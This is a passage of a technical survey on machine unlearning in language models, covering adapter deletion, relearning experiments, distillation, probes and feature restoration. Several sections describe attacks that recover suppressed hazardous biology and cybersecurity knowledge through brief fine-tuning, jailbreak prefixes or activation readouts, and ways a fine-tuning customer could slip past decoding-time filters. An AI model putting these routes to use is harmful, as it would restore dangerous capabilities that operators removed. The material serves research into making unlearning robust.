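*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind. It trains a LoRA adapter for each group of documents, and a separate retrieval model picks the adapter that best fits a user's question, skipping any the user isn't allowed to use. If someone asks for a document to be removed, the operator retrains only the adapter that was trained on it.

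They trained adapters on pages from 21 websites and gave the system the first half of each document to complete. They measured perplexity, which is 2 if the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Across four base models with about 7 billion weights each, perplexity was between 1.4 and 2.9 with the right adapter. After they removed the documents and retrained the adapter, it rose to between 11.9 and 25.8. Retraining one adapter took up to 80 times less computation than fine-tuning on the whole dataset. (Fleshman and colleagues put an adapter at less than 0.1% of the base model's parameters, but rank-64 adapters on every linear layer, which they used here, should come to about 2%.)

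The rise in perplexity shows that the adapter had supplied most of the memorized text, but the system may still retain traces of the documents. They came from public websites such as npr.org and wired.com, and the base models had probably trained on some of the same pages. Purging an adapter can't remove what the base model learned from those pages.

The retrieval model is another possible source of leaks. Fleshman and colleagues fit it to sample documents from every group, so the operator would have to refit it if one of those samples had to be deleted. They note that refitting takes little compute, but an operator who thinks only of the adapters might forget to do it.

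### Switching off layers

Retraining even one module can interrupt a service. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by dividing the fine-tuning data into slices and training the LoRA modules of different layers in sequence. The first module trains on slice 1. The second trains on slices 1 and 2 while the first stays frozen, and so on. If a record in slice 3 must be deleted, the operator switches off the third module and all later ones. The first two still work because they were not trained on slice 3.

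A deletion from slice 1 would disable every module, so Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues train several versions with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders might be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. The last version still has three working modules after a deletion from slice 1.

This training order reduced accuracy only slightly. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights scored 51.6% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. In an image-classification experiment with 1,000 deletion requests, deletion was in total 25 times faster than full retraining after each request and 2.8 times faster than the earlier design of Bourtoule and colleagues, which retrains from a saved copy of the model.

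The remaining modules meet the requirement that the deleted record contribute nothing, but not the requirement that the result be distributed like a retrained model. Retraining without one record from slice 3 would still use the rest of slice 3 and all of slice 4, while this system loses both until the next full retraining. The operator must also erase the switched-off modules, because they still contain what they learned.

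### Subtracting a module after merging

Exact deletion is sometimes possible even after merging. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each client's data, add all the resulting weight changes to the base model, and discard the copies. When a client asks for deletion, the operator repeats the fine-tuning on that client's data, which reproduces the same weight change, and subtracts that change from the merged model.

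For example, three clients might change one weight by 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, for a merged change of 0.4. To remove the second client's contribution, the operator recomputes the −0.1 and subtracts it, which leaves 0.5, the sum of the other two.

The second training run must reproduce the first exactly, with the same random seeds, software and hardware. The operator must also still have the data and train on it again to make the model forget it. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't remove anything from a base model trained in another way.

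Subtraction fails if one client's data influenced how the system treated another's. Some merging methods choose a common sign for each weight and drop changes with the opposite sign. Suppose three clients change a weight by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. The total is positive, so the method drops the −0.2 and adds the rest to get 0.4. If the first client leaves, subtracting its 0.3 gives 0.1. But without that client the total would have been negative, and the method would have kept only the −0.2.

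Kuo and colleagues avoid this by choosing the signs at random before training. Each client's training can change a weight only in the chosen direction or leave it alone, and the system stores a mask recording which weights that client changed. Applying a client's mask to the merged model recovers most of what plain merging loses. With 200 TOFU authors, plain merging did no better than a model that had never trained on them, while the masked version gave the correct answers a probability of 99%. Deleting 500 clients one by one would take 499 short training runs, compared with about 125,000 if the operator retrained on all remaining clients each time. Kuo and colleagues scaled the method to 2,500 clients using LoRA.

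Exact deletion is also possible without separate modules if the operator prepares for it. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a method that records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates during training. The training is then replayed from a checkpoint saved before the first deleted example, with zero-weight dummies in place of the deleted data. For one model, the replay matched a separate reference run in all 2,775,208,960 values. But deletion requests scattered through the data can require replaying nearly the whole run, which separate modules avoid.

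None of these designs affects copies that have already left the system. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attack by someone who kept the model from before the deletion. The attacker can compare its predictions with those of the updated model to steer generation toward the deleted text, even if the unlearning was exact. Deleting the text can therefore make it easier to extract from an old backup.

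### Editing an adapter that already holds the data

Containment works best if the operator knows in advance which data may have to be deleted together. Otherwise, a single adapter may hold both the content to delete and the content to keep. In *MAAT*, Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues (2026) study this situation. They used LoRA to teach facts to two small models, left the adapter unmerged, and then tried to remove half of the facts from it.

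Their method first trains the adapter to make the unwanted answers less likely, removing the part of each update that would conflict with the retained facts. It then zeroes the rank dimensions most involved in the unwanted answers and subtracts part of the adapter from itself. Finally, it trains the adapter to repair damage to the retained facts. A second language model judged whether each answer contained the true fact. The table shows the results for a Llama model with 3 billion weights.

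| | Unwanted facts absent from answers | Retained facts present in answers |
|---|---|---|
| MAAT | 77.4% | 71.6% |
| Further training on retained facts only | 77.4% | 35.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 57.4% | 53.2% |
| Subtracting the whole adapter | 99.8% | 0.4% |

MAAT has the best balance here, but its advantage nearly disappears on TOFU. It scored 67.5% and 46.6% there, compared with 67.0% and 45.1% for further training on the retained facts alone.

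Yagnik and colleagues describe subtracting the whole adapter as catastrophic forgetting. But by the formula they give for their partial subtraction, subtracting the whole adapter once leaves zero, which is the same as discarding it. The actual calculation may have differed, since a score of 0.4% seems low even for a base model that never saw the adapter's training data. If the subtraction did amount to discarding the adapter, it is the only method in the table that certainly deletes what the adapter learned. It fails on the retained facts because they were in the same adapter, and using two separate adapters would have made the editing unnecessary.

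MAAT keeps the edited adapter in use, with no guarantee that the unwanted facts have been removed from it. Yagnik and colleagues did not test MAAT with adversarial paraphrases, which they say are needed to distinguish real unlearning from suppressed recall. One of their experiments gives a reason to doubt that the facts are gone. In a version without the subtraction step, a more thorough repair phase lowered the forgetting score from 48% to 43%, and the overlap between the model's answers and the unwanted facts rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The drop in the forgetting score is only five questions out of 100, but they attribute it to the repair restoring forgotten content, even though the repair included a term meant to prevent this.

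## What relearning experiments show

When Yagnik and colleagues trained an edited adapter on facts they wanted to keep, some of the facts they had tried to remove seemed to return. In relearning experiments, researchers deliberately provoke this effect by briefly training an unlearned model, and they measure how quickly the forgotten content comes back. If it comes back much faster than a model could learn it for the first time, the weights probably still contained part of it.

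### Telling recovery from teaching

A complete experiment has four steps.

1. Measure how well the unlearned model does on the forgotten material.
2. Train the model briefly on a small amount of data.
3. Measure its performance again at regular intervals.
4. Give the same training to a model that never had the material, and compare the two learning curves.

Relearning experiments need a control model that never learned the behavior, because training can teach a model something new as well as restore something old. If a model that has unlearned Korean trains on Korean text, it will get better at predicting Korean, but so will a model that has never seen Korean. The improvement is evidence that some knowledge remained only if the first model improves faster than the second.

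For most large models, nobody has trained the comparison model. Experimenters can instead use a different control, testing only facts that the relearning data doesn't contain. Suppose an attacker trains a model on the birthplace of an invented novelist. The model may then give the birthplace because it learned it from the attacker's data. But if it also gives the title of her second novel, and nobody could guess that title from the attacker's data, the title must already have been in the weights before the attacker's training. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) notes that Deeb and Roger recovered forgotten knowledge in 2024 by training on similar facts.

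In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether relearning restores knowledge that is missing from the relearning data. They used gradient ascent to make a small model unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors, then kept the title of one book by each author out of the relearning data. One test prompt asked the model to continue a list of an author's famous books that began with "Promise by the Seine". The original model added "Le Petit Sultan", and the unlearned model added "Tensor Law". After training on questions and answers that mentioned only the first book, the unlearned model gave "Le Petit Sultan" again. The model is unlikely to have guessed this title, because it is invented.

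A similar experiment used Harry Potter. The relearning text left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model output "Emily", and the retrained one output "Hermione Granger". This result is a little harder to interpret, because the model had almost certainly been trained on text about Hermione before the experimenters fine-tuned it on the books. The name may have come from that earlier training, but either way it was still in the weights.

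The attack recovered more than 70% of the missing keywords when unlearning had been light, and fewer when it had been heavier. On TOFU, success fell if the attacker trained the model for more than 40 steps. An experimenter who tested the model only at the end of a long training run could therefore miss an earlier recovery.

Hu and colleagues also restored an unlearned model's answers about hazardous biology by training it on general paragraphs based on public articles. For one question about influenza, a GPT-4 judge gave the original model's answer an 8, the unlearned model's a 1 and the relearned model's an 8. But the judge scored the answers for relevance, not correctness, so this result is weaker evidence than the book titles.

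### Identical outputs, different relearning

Many unlearning methods train a model to change its outputs on the forget set. At best, such training would produce a model whose outputs match those of the retrained reference. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether even such a model would resist relearning.

One experiment used two language models with 100 million weights each. The bilingual model was trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The English-only model was trained on just the English tokens, so it could serve as the retrained reference for unlearning Korean.

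They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's predictions on both English and Korean text, until the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was close to zero. As a control, they trained a third, randomly initialized model to imitate the same English-only model on the same text.

Finally, they attacked all three models by training each on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. That is less than 1% of the Korean the bilingual model was originally trained on. They measured each model's loss on unseen Korean text every five steps. They repeated the attack with ten learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and reported the attacker's best result at each measurement.

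| Model | Starting weights | Predictions before the attack | Relearning of Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-only | Random | The standard for comparison | Slow |
| Bilingual, trained to imitate it | Already trained on English and Korean | Almost identical | Much faster |
| New model, trained to imitate it | Random | Almost identical | About as slow as English-only |

The bilingual model relearned fastest at every learning rate, so the result doesn't depend on the attacker happening to choose a good one. Small remaining differences in output probably don't explain its speed either, because the new model also learned to match the same predictions almost exactly and didn't relearn quickly.

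A second experiment, on arithmetic, gave the same result with models of 300 million weights. The models were meant to forget multiplication and division, which they had learned from equations such as "36 / 9 = 4" and from word problems, and to keep addition and subtraction. This experiment also makes it unlikely that additional training had made the models faster learners in general. In the language experiment, the bilingual model had trained on twice as much text as its reference, but here the reference model trained on additional English in place of the multiplication and division problems.

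All these models are tiny compared with the ones behind current chatbots. But one good example is enough to show that a model with the same outputs as a reference model may respond differently to further training.

### How this can happen

A model with two weights can show the same effect. Suppose its score for the answer "Lisbon" is *g* × *k*, where *k* stores the association between the novelist and the city, and *g* controls how much of it reaches the output. The original model has *g* = 1 and *k* = 5, so its score is 5. An unlearning method that trains on outputs can bring the score to 0 by setting *g* to 0 and leaving *k* at 5. A model that never learned the fact might have *g* = 0 and *k* = 0.1, which also gives a score of 0.

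Both models are now trained toward a score of 5, using gradient descent to minimize half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.01. Each step changes *g* by 0.01 × the error × *k*. In the suppressed model, the first step raises *g* by 0.01 × 5 × 5 = 0.25, so the score becomes 1.25. In the other model, the first step raises *g* by 0.01 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.005, so the score becomes 0.0005. After eight steps, the score is about 4.5 in the suppressed model and 0.004 in the other.

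Before the attack, both models give "Lisbon" exactly the same score, so no question can distinguish them. The difference appears only when someone changes the weights. A real model has billions of weights and no single *k*, but training on its outputs can likewise stop as soon as they are right, regardless of what remains in the earlier layers.

### Distilling into fresh weights

One possible remedy is to train a new model from random weights using only another model's outputs, as in the experiment, so that it has no *k* left over from earlier training. Lee and colleagues tested this with ordinary unlearning methods in place of the ideal reference, which an operator normally wouldn't have. They applied these methods to the bilingual model's Korean, then trained a randomly initialized student to imitate the resulting model.

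The experiments tested three unlearning methods. One combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Another, MaxEnt, trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when given forget-set text. The third, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushed the model's activations on that text in a random direction. With all three, a student model trained to imitate the unlearned model relearned more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the forget set.

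The student's resistance to relearning depended partly on its teacher. On arithmetic, the RMU teacher had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, the skills meant to be removed. The MaxEnt teacher had 80% and 1.3%, and its student was more resistant.

A student can resist relearning and still behave unlike the retrained reference. MaxEnt raised the bilingual model's loss on Korean from 3.5 to about 12. Uniform guessing over its vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.5, so the unlearned model's predictions on Korean were close to uniform, as are those of a student that copies it. A model trained only on English would presumably not do this, since it would assign some tokens higher probability than others even on unfamiliar text. As with the models that scored too low on MUSE, this difference could reveal what the operator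 wanted to hide.

### Adding noise instead of starting over

Training a student from random weights takes about as much compute as training a new model. Lee and colleagues reduce the compute needed with UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a copy of the unlearned model damaged with noise.

1. Unlearn the forget set with an ordinary method, and keep a copy of the result as the teacher.
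2. Make a student by replacing every weight θ with (1 − α)θ + αβN, where N is a random number of the kind used to initialize a new model.
3. Train the student to imitate the teacher until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the training data once.

The mixing coefficient α runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much of the old weight is lost, while β sets the strength of the noise. (This α is unrelated to the ones in UCD and LoRA.) Suppose a weight is 0.08, α is 0.6, β is 0.1 and N is −0.05. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.05) = 0.032 − 0.003 = 0.029. Most of the damage here comes from shrinking the weight, and Lee and colleagues found that shrinking can work even without noise. If α and β are both 1, the old weight is lost completely and the student starts from random weights.

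They measured robustness on a scale where 0 is the ordinary unlearned model and 1 is a model trained on perfectly filtered data. If, after a relearning attack, the unlearned model scored 80% on multiplication, the filtered-data model 20%, and the UNDO model 35%, the UNDO model's robustness would be (35 − 80) ÷ (20 − 80) = 0.75. Robustness rose with α, and so did the training needed to repair the student. An α of 0.2 helped noticeably for Korean, but arithmetic required at least 0.55.

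At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining with perfect data filtering while using 60% to 80% of the compute, a modest reduction for an operator whose model took months to train. It reduces labeling much more. Filtering requires someone to decide whether each training document belongs to the forget set. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the data, because the unlearning step works from a small sample and the imitation step uses unlabeled text.

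The filtered models still learned from the attack data, since nothing prevents a model from learning Korean for the first time. UNDO has the same limit. A model that matches the filtered ones gives an attacker no head start, but an attacker with enough data and compute could still teach it everything it lacks.

On a more realistic task, the results were less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion weights, with α at 0.25 and no noise. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to seven kinds of relearning attack. But scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and usefulness. They suggest that the model had too little repair, because they trained the student on text amounting to 0.015% of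 the model's original training data, compared with 20% to 35% in the smaller experiments. This is plausible, but until someone does the longer training run, the claim that UNDO matches retraining rests on small models built for the purpose.

### The distilled form of Divergence Decoding

Merchant and Levy's distilled model starts from the original weights and learns to imitate the large model steered by two helpers. The bilingual model was similarly trained to imitate the English-only one, so the distilled model would probably relearn the forget set quickly. This is an inference from a similar procedure, not a measurement of their model.

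If anything, two differences make the inference stronger. Merchant and Levy trained only on the forget set, whereas Lee and colleagues trained on English and Korean text like the bilingual model's original training data, which gave them far more opportunity to overwrite old weights. The steered teacher also only approximates a retrained model, whereas the English-only model actually was one. However, Merchant and Levy's training signal was strongest in the middle layers, so it might disturb stored facts more than a change near the output would, though only a relearning test could show how much.

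An operator could make the distilled model more resistant to relearning by starting from fresh or noised weights, but would then have to repeat a large share of the original training. TOFU would require less retraining because the models learned about the invented authors in a short fine-tuning run, so a student could start from the model as it was before that run. But an operator who has this earlier model can fine-tune it on the retain set and doesn't need Divergence Decoding.

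### When the score falls to zero

A relearning curve is hard to interpret if unlearning has broken the whole model. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to make a model with 6 billion weights unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code over 100 successive requests. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 0. They then tried five ways of restoring it.

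| Recovery attempt | Accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 0.00% |
| Five examples from the forget set in the prompt | 0.01% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.03% |
| A jailbreak prefix | 0.03% |
| Brief retraining | 78.21% |

An evaluator who only prompted the model would have concluded that the content was gone. Retraining restored almost all the lost accuracy, but this doesn't by itself show that the model had retained the abstracts. The retraining used the forget set, so it could have taught the model the abstracts again. The experiment also didn't include a comparison model that had never seen the abstracts.

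Xu and colleagues provide a partial control by varying the relearning data. The percentages in the first column are the amount of relearning data relative to the size of the forget set.

| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on unrelated data brought accuracy back to 65.7%, although that data can't supply the contents of particular abstracts. This could mean that the model had retained the abstracts all along, but some unknown part of the 65.7% must come from general language ability. A working model that had never seen these abstracts would still predict many of their words correctly. Gradient ascent had left the model unable to do much of anything, and training on unrelated text would help restore that general ability.

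Their results on other tasks give clearer evidence that a model can score zero on a task and still have the ability to do it. With a slightly lower learning rate, the same procedure unintentionally reduced the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 39.6% to 0. Relearning on the abstracts and code, which was not meant to restore mathematics either, returned it to 39.9%. Abstracts and code are unlikely to teach a model grade-school mathematics from scratch to its former level, so the ability must have survived in the weights.

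A high enough learning rate made the damage permanent but left the model useless. After relearning, accuracy reached only 2.1% on the forget set and 1.8% on the retain set. Xu and colleagues found one method that seemed to cause lasting forgetting without ruining the model. It updates only the weights that most influence the forget set. In one run, forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and recovered to just 31.5%, while retain-set accuracy fell from 65.5% to 51.4% and recovered to 53.5%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The caution is appropriate because the attacker in that run trained only on unrelated data, whereas a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments.

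### Resistance or collapse

To address the problem of broken models, Ataee and Triantafillou applied a range of unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B to reduce its hazardous knowledge, as measured by WMDP, and then attacked eleven of the resulting models with the same relearning budget. They also measured the model's sensitivity to each of its weights before and after unlearning. Sensitivity on a given text is the squared gradient of the loss with respect to a weight, which is large if a small change in that weight would greatly affect how well the model predicts the text. They compared the changes in sensitivity on hazardous text and on unrelated Wikipedia articles to see whether each method had mainly affected how the model processes hazardous text.

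| State after unlearning | Number of models | Change in sensitivity on unrelated text | Accuracy regained on hazardous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | 3 | Under 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Changed, but still working | 5 | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Broken | 3 | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

Every model that had lost some hazardous knowledge and still worked regained accuracy after the attack. The other six of the eleven models might appear from the last column to have resisted it, but three of them had never forgotten anything and so had nothing to regain, and three, including the one trained with gradient ascent, had collapsed to the level of guessing and stayed there.

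The model treated with RMU regained 27.4 points of accuracy, and one treated with a variant of RMU regained 30.2. A rough calculation suggests that this was nearly everything they had lost. The broken models lost 55% to 59% of their original accuracy, which brought them down to chance. If chance is 25%, as on questions with four options, the original accuracy was between about 56% and 61%. RMU had lowered it by 48%, or 27 to 29 points. WMDP offers no version of Llama trained without the hazardous material for comparison, so some of the gain could be new learning. The broken models gained almost nothing with the same relearning budget, but this is weak evidence against new learning because they may have been too damaged to learn.

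Among the eleven models, those whose sensitivity on hazardous text changed more also tended to recover more (rank correlation 0.65). Removal therefore tended to be less lasting in the models with larger internal changes, so a large change isn't evidence that removal will last. Ataee and Triantafillou don't treat the measure as proof either way.

### A method that mostly resisted

JensUn, a method presented in *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025), withstands several relearning attacks without breaking the model. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the forget set and to keep its original predictions on the retain set. It measures the distance to both targets with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has a fixed upper limit. The divergence's gradient is also close to zero at first, when the model gives "No idea" almost no probability, so the early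 steps change the model only slightly. This lets the operator train for longer without damaging the model.

The forget set contained 100 questions about five historical events, such as the Salem witch trials and the Challenger disaster. Singh and colleagues counted a fact as remembered if the model correctly answered any version of the question, including 15 paraphrases. By this standard, the original Llama model with 3 billion weights answered 76% of the questions correctly. They then retrained the unlearned models either on unrelated facts or on the retain set, which covered similar events such as the Moon landing.

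| Method and number of unlearning steps | Before relearning | After unrelated facts | After retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain training, 400 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL divergence in place of Jensen-Shannon, 400 | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU, 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn, 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

After 400 steps of unlearning, JensUn had the lowest scores by a wide margin. After 200 steps, though, training on the retain set raised its score by 23 points, compared with 12 for RMU. The comparison also depends on whether one uses the final score or the rise. Training on unrelated facts raised RMU's score by only 3 points, about as little as JensUn's, and RMU ended up higher mainly because unlearning had lowered its score less.

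In a stronger attack, Singh and colleagues gave the attacker the forgotten questions and answers for two of the five events and tested the model on the other three. The model answered 5% of the held-out questions after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. In another test, on the witch trials alone, the attacker trained on up to 10 of the 20 questions and recovered at most one of the remaining answers.

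The model resists relearning and still works, since a judge rated its ordinary answers about as good as the original's. This is surprising because JensUn trains the original weights on outputs, the approach that failed in the Korean experiment. One possible reason is that the historical attack is harder. Training on any Korean sentence helps with every other one, while learning when the Challenger broke apart does little to recall who was executed at Salem. The attacker in the historical experiment mostly had to undo a habit of answering "No idea", and 400 steps of training may have entrenched that habit without changing the model's underlying knowledge. The rise from 5% to 15% also suggests that more training would recover more. The failed attacks show only that these attackers didn't succeed with this data and this number of steps.

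A failed relearning attack does not establish that the influence of particular records is gone, because relearning tests measure knowledge and abilities. If a person wants her blog posts removed from a model, their influence may be too slight to speed up relearning, and a relearning curve would not show it.

### What this means for decoding-time methods

A decoding-time method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can recover the suppressed behavior without any training. By this measure, decoding-time methods do worse than every weight update described above.

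Relearning tests also reveal little about a suppressing adapter that the operator keeps as a separate module, because an attacker with enough access to retrain the model could instead switch the adapter off. *BLADE* reports that its adapter-based method withstands several kinds of prompt attack but fails when an attacker retrains the model on the original forget set. Its explanation is that training moves the model just far enough to hide the content. Relearning tests become informative once the operator has merged the adapter into the weights and discarded the original, because the result is then a weight update like the others.

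Hu and colleagues include customers of fine-tuning services among their attackers, since the attack requires only the ability to train the model and read its answers. Screening the uploaded examples may not help much, because the relearning data can be as harmless as a list of an author's other books. With a decoding-time method, the outcome depends on whether the company running the service keeps the decoding layer on the customized copy. If it doesn't, the suppressed content returns after any training job, even one that teaches the model to write polite emails, because the recovery comes entirely from leaving out that layer.

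If the decoding-time layer stays in place, the customer has to overcome it to restore the behavior. With UCD, fine-tuning could do this by making the large model more confident in the suppressed answer, because the helper models' correction is too weak to suppress answers that the large model is nearly certain of. A strict ban on the token would still work after such fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning could also get around the layer without overpowering it. A customer might train the model to spell its answers backward, a form in which the helpers' predictions about Lisbon should not differ. GUARD's classifier reads the large model's activations, which fine-tuning changes, so it might no longer recognize a question about the forget set. These are inferences from how the methods work, but an operator could check them by attacking a customized copy with the layer switched on. The comparison should be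 a retrained model given the same fine-tuning, since a customer can teach either model the answer directly.

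## What inspection of the model's internals shows

A relearning experiment detects retained knowledge by training the model further. Researchers can also look for it without further training, by examining the model's activations as it produces an answer. If an unlearned model writes "Porto" but its middle layers still encode "Lisbon", the unlearning method has suppressed the answer without removing it.

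### Three ways to look

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that separates true statements from false ones and works best on the middle layers of small models such as Llama-3-8B. *LUMOS* (2026) uses a similar probe to test whether a model has retained an answer, regardless of its output.

1. For each question, prepare one text that ends with a correct answer and one that ends with a wrong answer.
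2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations for the last token at every layer.
3. For each layer, train a classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart. It computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the activations h plus a constant, and turns the result into a probability.
4. Pick the layer that does best on a separate set of questions, and test its probe on questions that played no part in the training.

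The logit lens needs no training because it reuses the matrix that turns the model's final activations into logits. The tester multiplies an earlier layer's activations by this matrix and looks at which token scores highest. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores of A, B, C and D at each layer on multiple-choice questions. A model that has learned to hide an answer might give the highest score to the right letter at layer 20 and to a wrong one at the last layer.

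Feature restoration changes an unlearned model's activations to see whether the old behavior returns. It often relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to convert an activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and to reconstruct the activation from that list. Each number is a "feature", and some features are active mainly for one recognizable thing, such as pictures of birds. The tester finds the features for the target, replaces their values in the unlearned model with values from the original model, and runs the remaining layers.

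### Decoding-time methods leave every reading unchanged

Methods like UCD act after the large model's last layer and don't change its weights, so its activations for a given text are the same with or without them. A probe or a logit lens takes only activations as input, so its output is also the same. If a probe gave "Lisbon" a probability of 0.93 before the operator switched UCD on, it still gives 0.93 afterwards, even though the system's probability for "Lisbon" has dropped from 0.80 to 0.15.

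The argument holds only if the tester gives both systems the same text and uses the same probe. A language model's earlier output becomes part of its input, so the activations diverge once one system has written "Lisbon" and the other "Porto". *LUMOS* takes its wrong answers from the model's own output where it can, so a new probe trained after switching UCD on could differ slightly even though the model has not changed.

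The argument does not apply to an added instruction, because the instruction changes the text the model reads. An adapter that suppresses the behavior changes the activations from the first layer it modifies onward, but only while it is attached.

The argument shows only that the method removed nothing, not that the original model knew the answer. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) makes a similar point about experiments that freeze part of a network. The frozen part keeps its information by construction, so finding it there isn't evidence of what training tends to preserve.

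### What training can hide

When a method changes the weights, only an experiment can show whether the information survives. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* proves that it can survive even when the output contains no trace of it. The proof uses the fact that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Suppose the last layer produces two numbers, *a* and *s*, and the logits are *a* + 2*s* for Lisbon and −*a* + 2*s* for Porto. Changing *s* moves both logits by the same amount, so the probabilities depend only on *a*. If *s* encodes the novelist's true birthplace, users can't learn it from the answers, but a probe can read it directly.

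*Do LLMs Really Forget?* tests real unlearning methods with a stronger readout than a linear probe. At each layer, it trains a copy of the model's output matrix to produce the forgotten answers, using 80% of the forget-set questions for training and the rest for testing. One MUSE question asks in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After negative preference optimization, the model outputs 2004, while the readout from layer 28 gives the correct year, 2005. For almost all the methods tested on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the models' hidden layers leaked more than their output.

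Linear probes had not detected the hazardous knowledge in the RMU model. That model also had the lowest multiple-choice score on hazardous biology, 31.2%, compared with 42.5% for negative preference optimization. Yet the trained readout recovered more from the RMU model than from the negative preference optimization model. A model can fail a multiple-choice question merely because its ranking of the four answer letters is scrambled, so the score is a weak test of what the activations contain.

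One response is to train the model until such readouts fail. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* presents a method for this called PARS. After a relearning attack on MUSE's news articles, the PARS model scored 26.8 for verbatim copying and 45.3 for knowledge, compared with 41.3 and 50.1 for an earlier method designed to resist relearning. (The paper reports these as reductions of 61% and 19%, but the scores imply 35% and 10%.) On TOFU, PARS did no better after relearning than negative preference optimization. Training against a readout seems to help somewhat, but the model may still hold much of the content even when the readout fails.

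Whether fine-tuning removes a behavior or only suppresses it also depends on how long training lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained models on an invented grammar in which each symbol can be written in several equivalent ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of these. The models soon stopped producing the dropped forms. But for orders of magnitude more steps, they still represented the dropped forms as synonyms of the kept ones and used them correctly when they appeared in the context. This ability decayed only later, as small random changes to the weights accumulated. Halving the learning rate doubled the time to suppression but quadrupled the time to decay. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in a model trained on bilingual text and then on only one of the languages. An unlearning run that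 stops as soon as the outputs look right may well stop before the underlying ability has decayed.

### Restoring features in image classifiers

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied feature restoration to twelve unlearning methods. They used an image classifier rather than a language model. It was a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection, which they fine-tuned to sort pictures into ten classes. Each method had to make the classifier forget one class, either birds in one dataset or gas pumps in another.

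They chose 20 features for birds and 40 for gas pumps, picking those that were active for most pictures of the class and few others. Switching these features off in the original model lowered accuracy on the class by 83 to 99 points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one point. In the unlearned model, they then set each feature to

unlearned value + α × (original value − unlearned value),

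with α at 10. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class before and after restoration, at whichever of three layers gave the highest result.

| Method | Birds, before | Birds, after | Gas pumps, before | Gas pumps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Training on random labels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Weakening selected weights (SSD) | 1.3% | 48.3% | 0% | 38.6% |
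| Resetting layers (EU-K) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Eight of the twelve methods rose above 80% on both datasets. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress a class without deleting it.

The retraining result weakens this conclusion. The retrained classifier never saw the forgotten class during fine-tuning, so it has no influence from those pictures to restore. Jang and colleagues suggest that it learned to recognize birds during its general pretraining, which is plausible and matters to someone who wants all knowledge of birds gone. But if a correctly retrained model fails a test, that test can't show whether the influence of the fine-tuning pictures remains.

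The restored values may also supply part of the answer. If a feature is 2 in the original model and 0 in the unlearned one, the formula sets it to 20, ten times its original strength. The later layers then receive a very strong signal for a bird, taken from a model that had just recognized one. Running the same test on a network never trained on birds would show how much of the effect comes from the injected values.

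EU-K's zeros show only that the layers after the injection no longer turn those features into the old answer. Any early layer that was not reset still computes the same activations for a picture of a bird, for the same reason as with decoding-time methods.

### When a readout finds nothing

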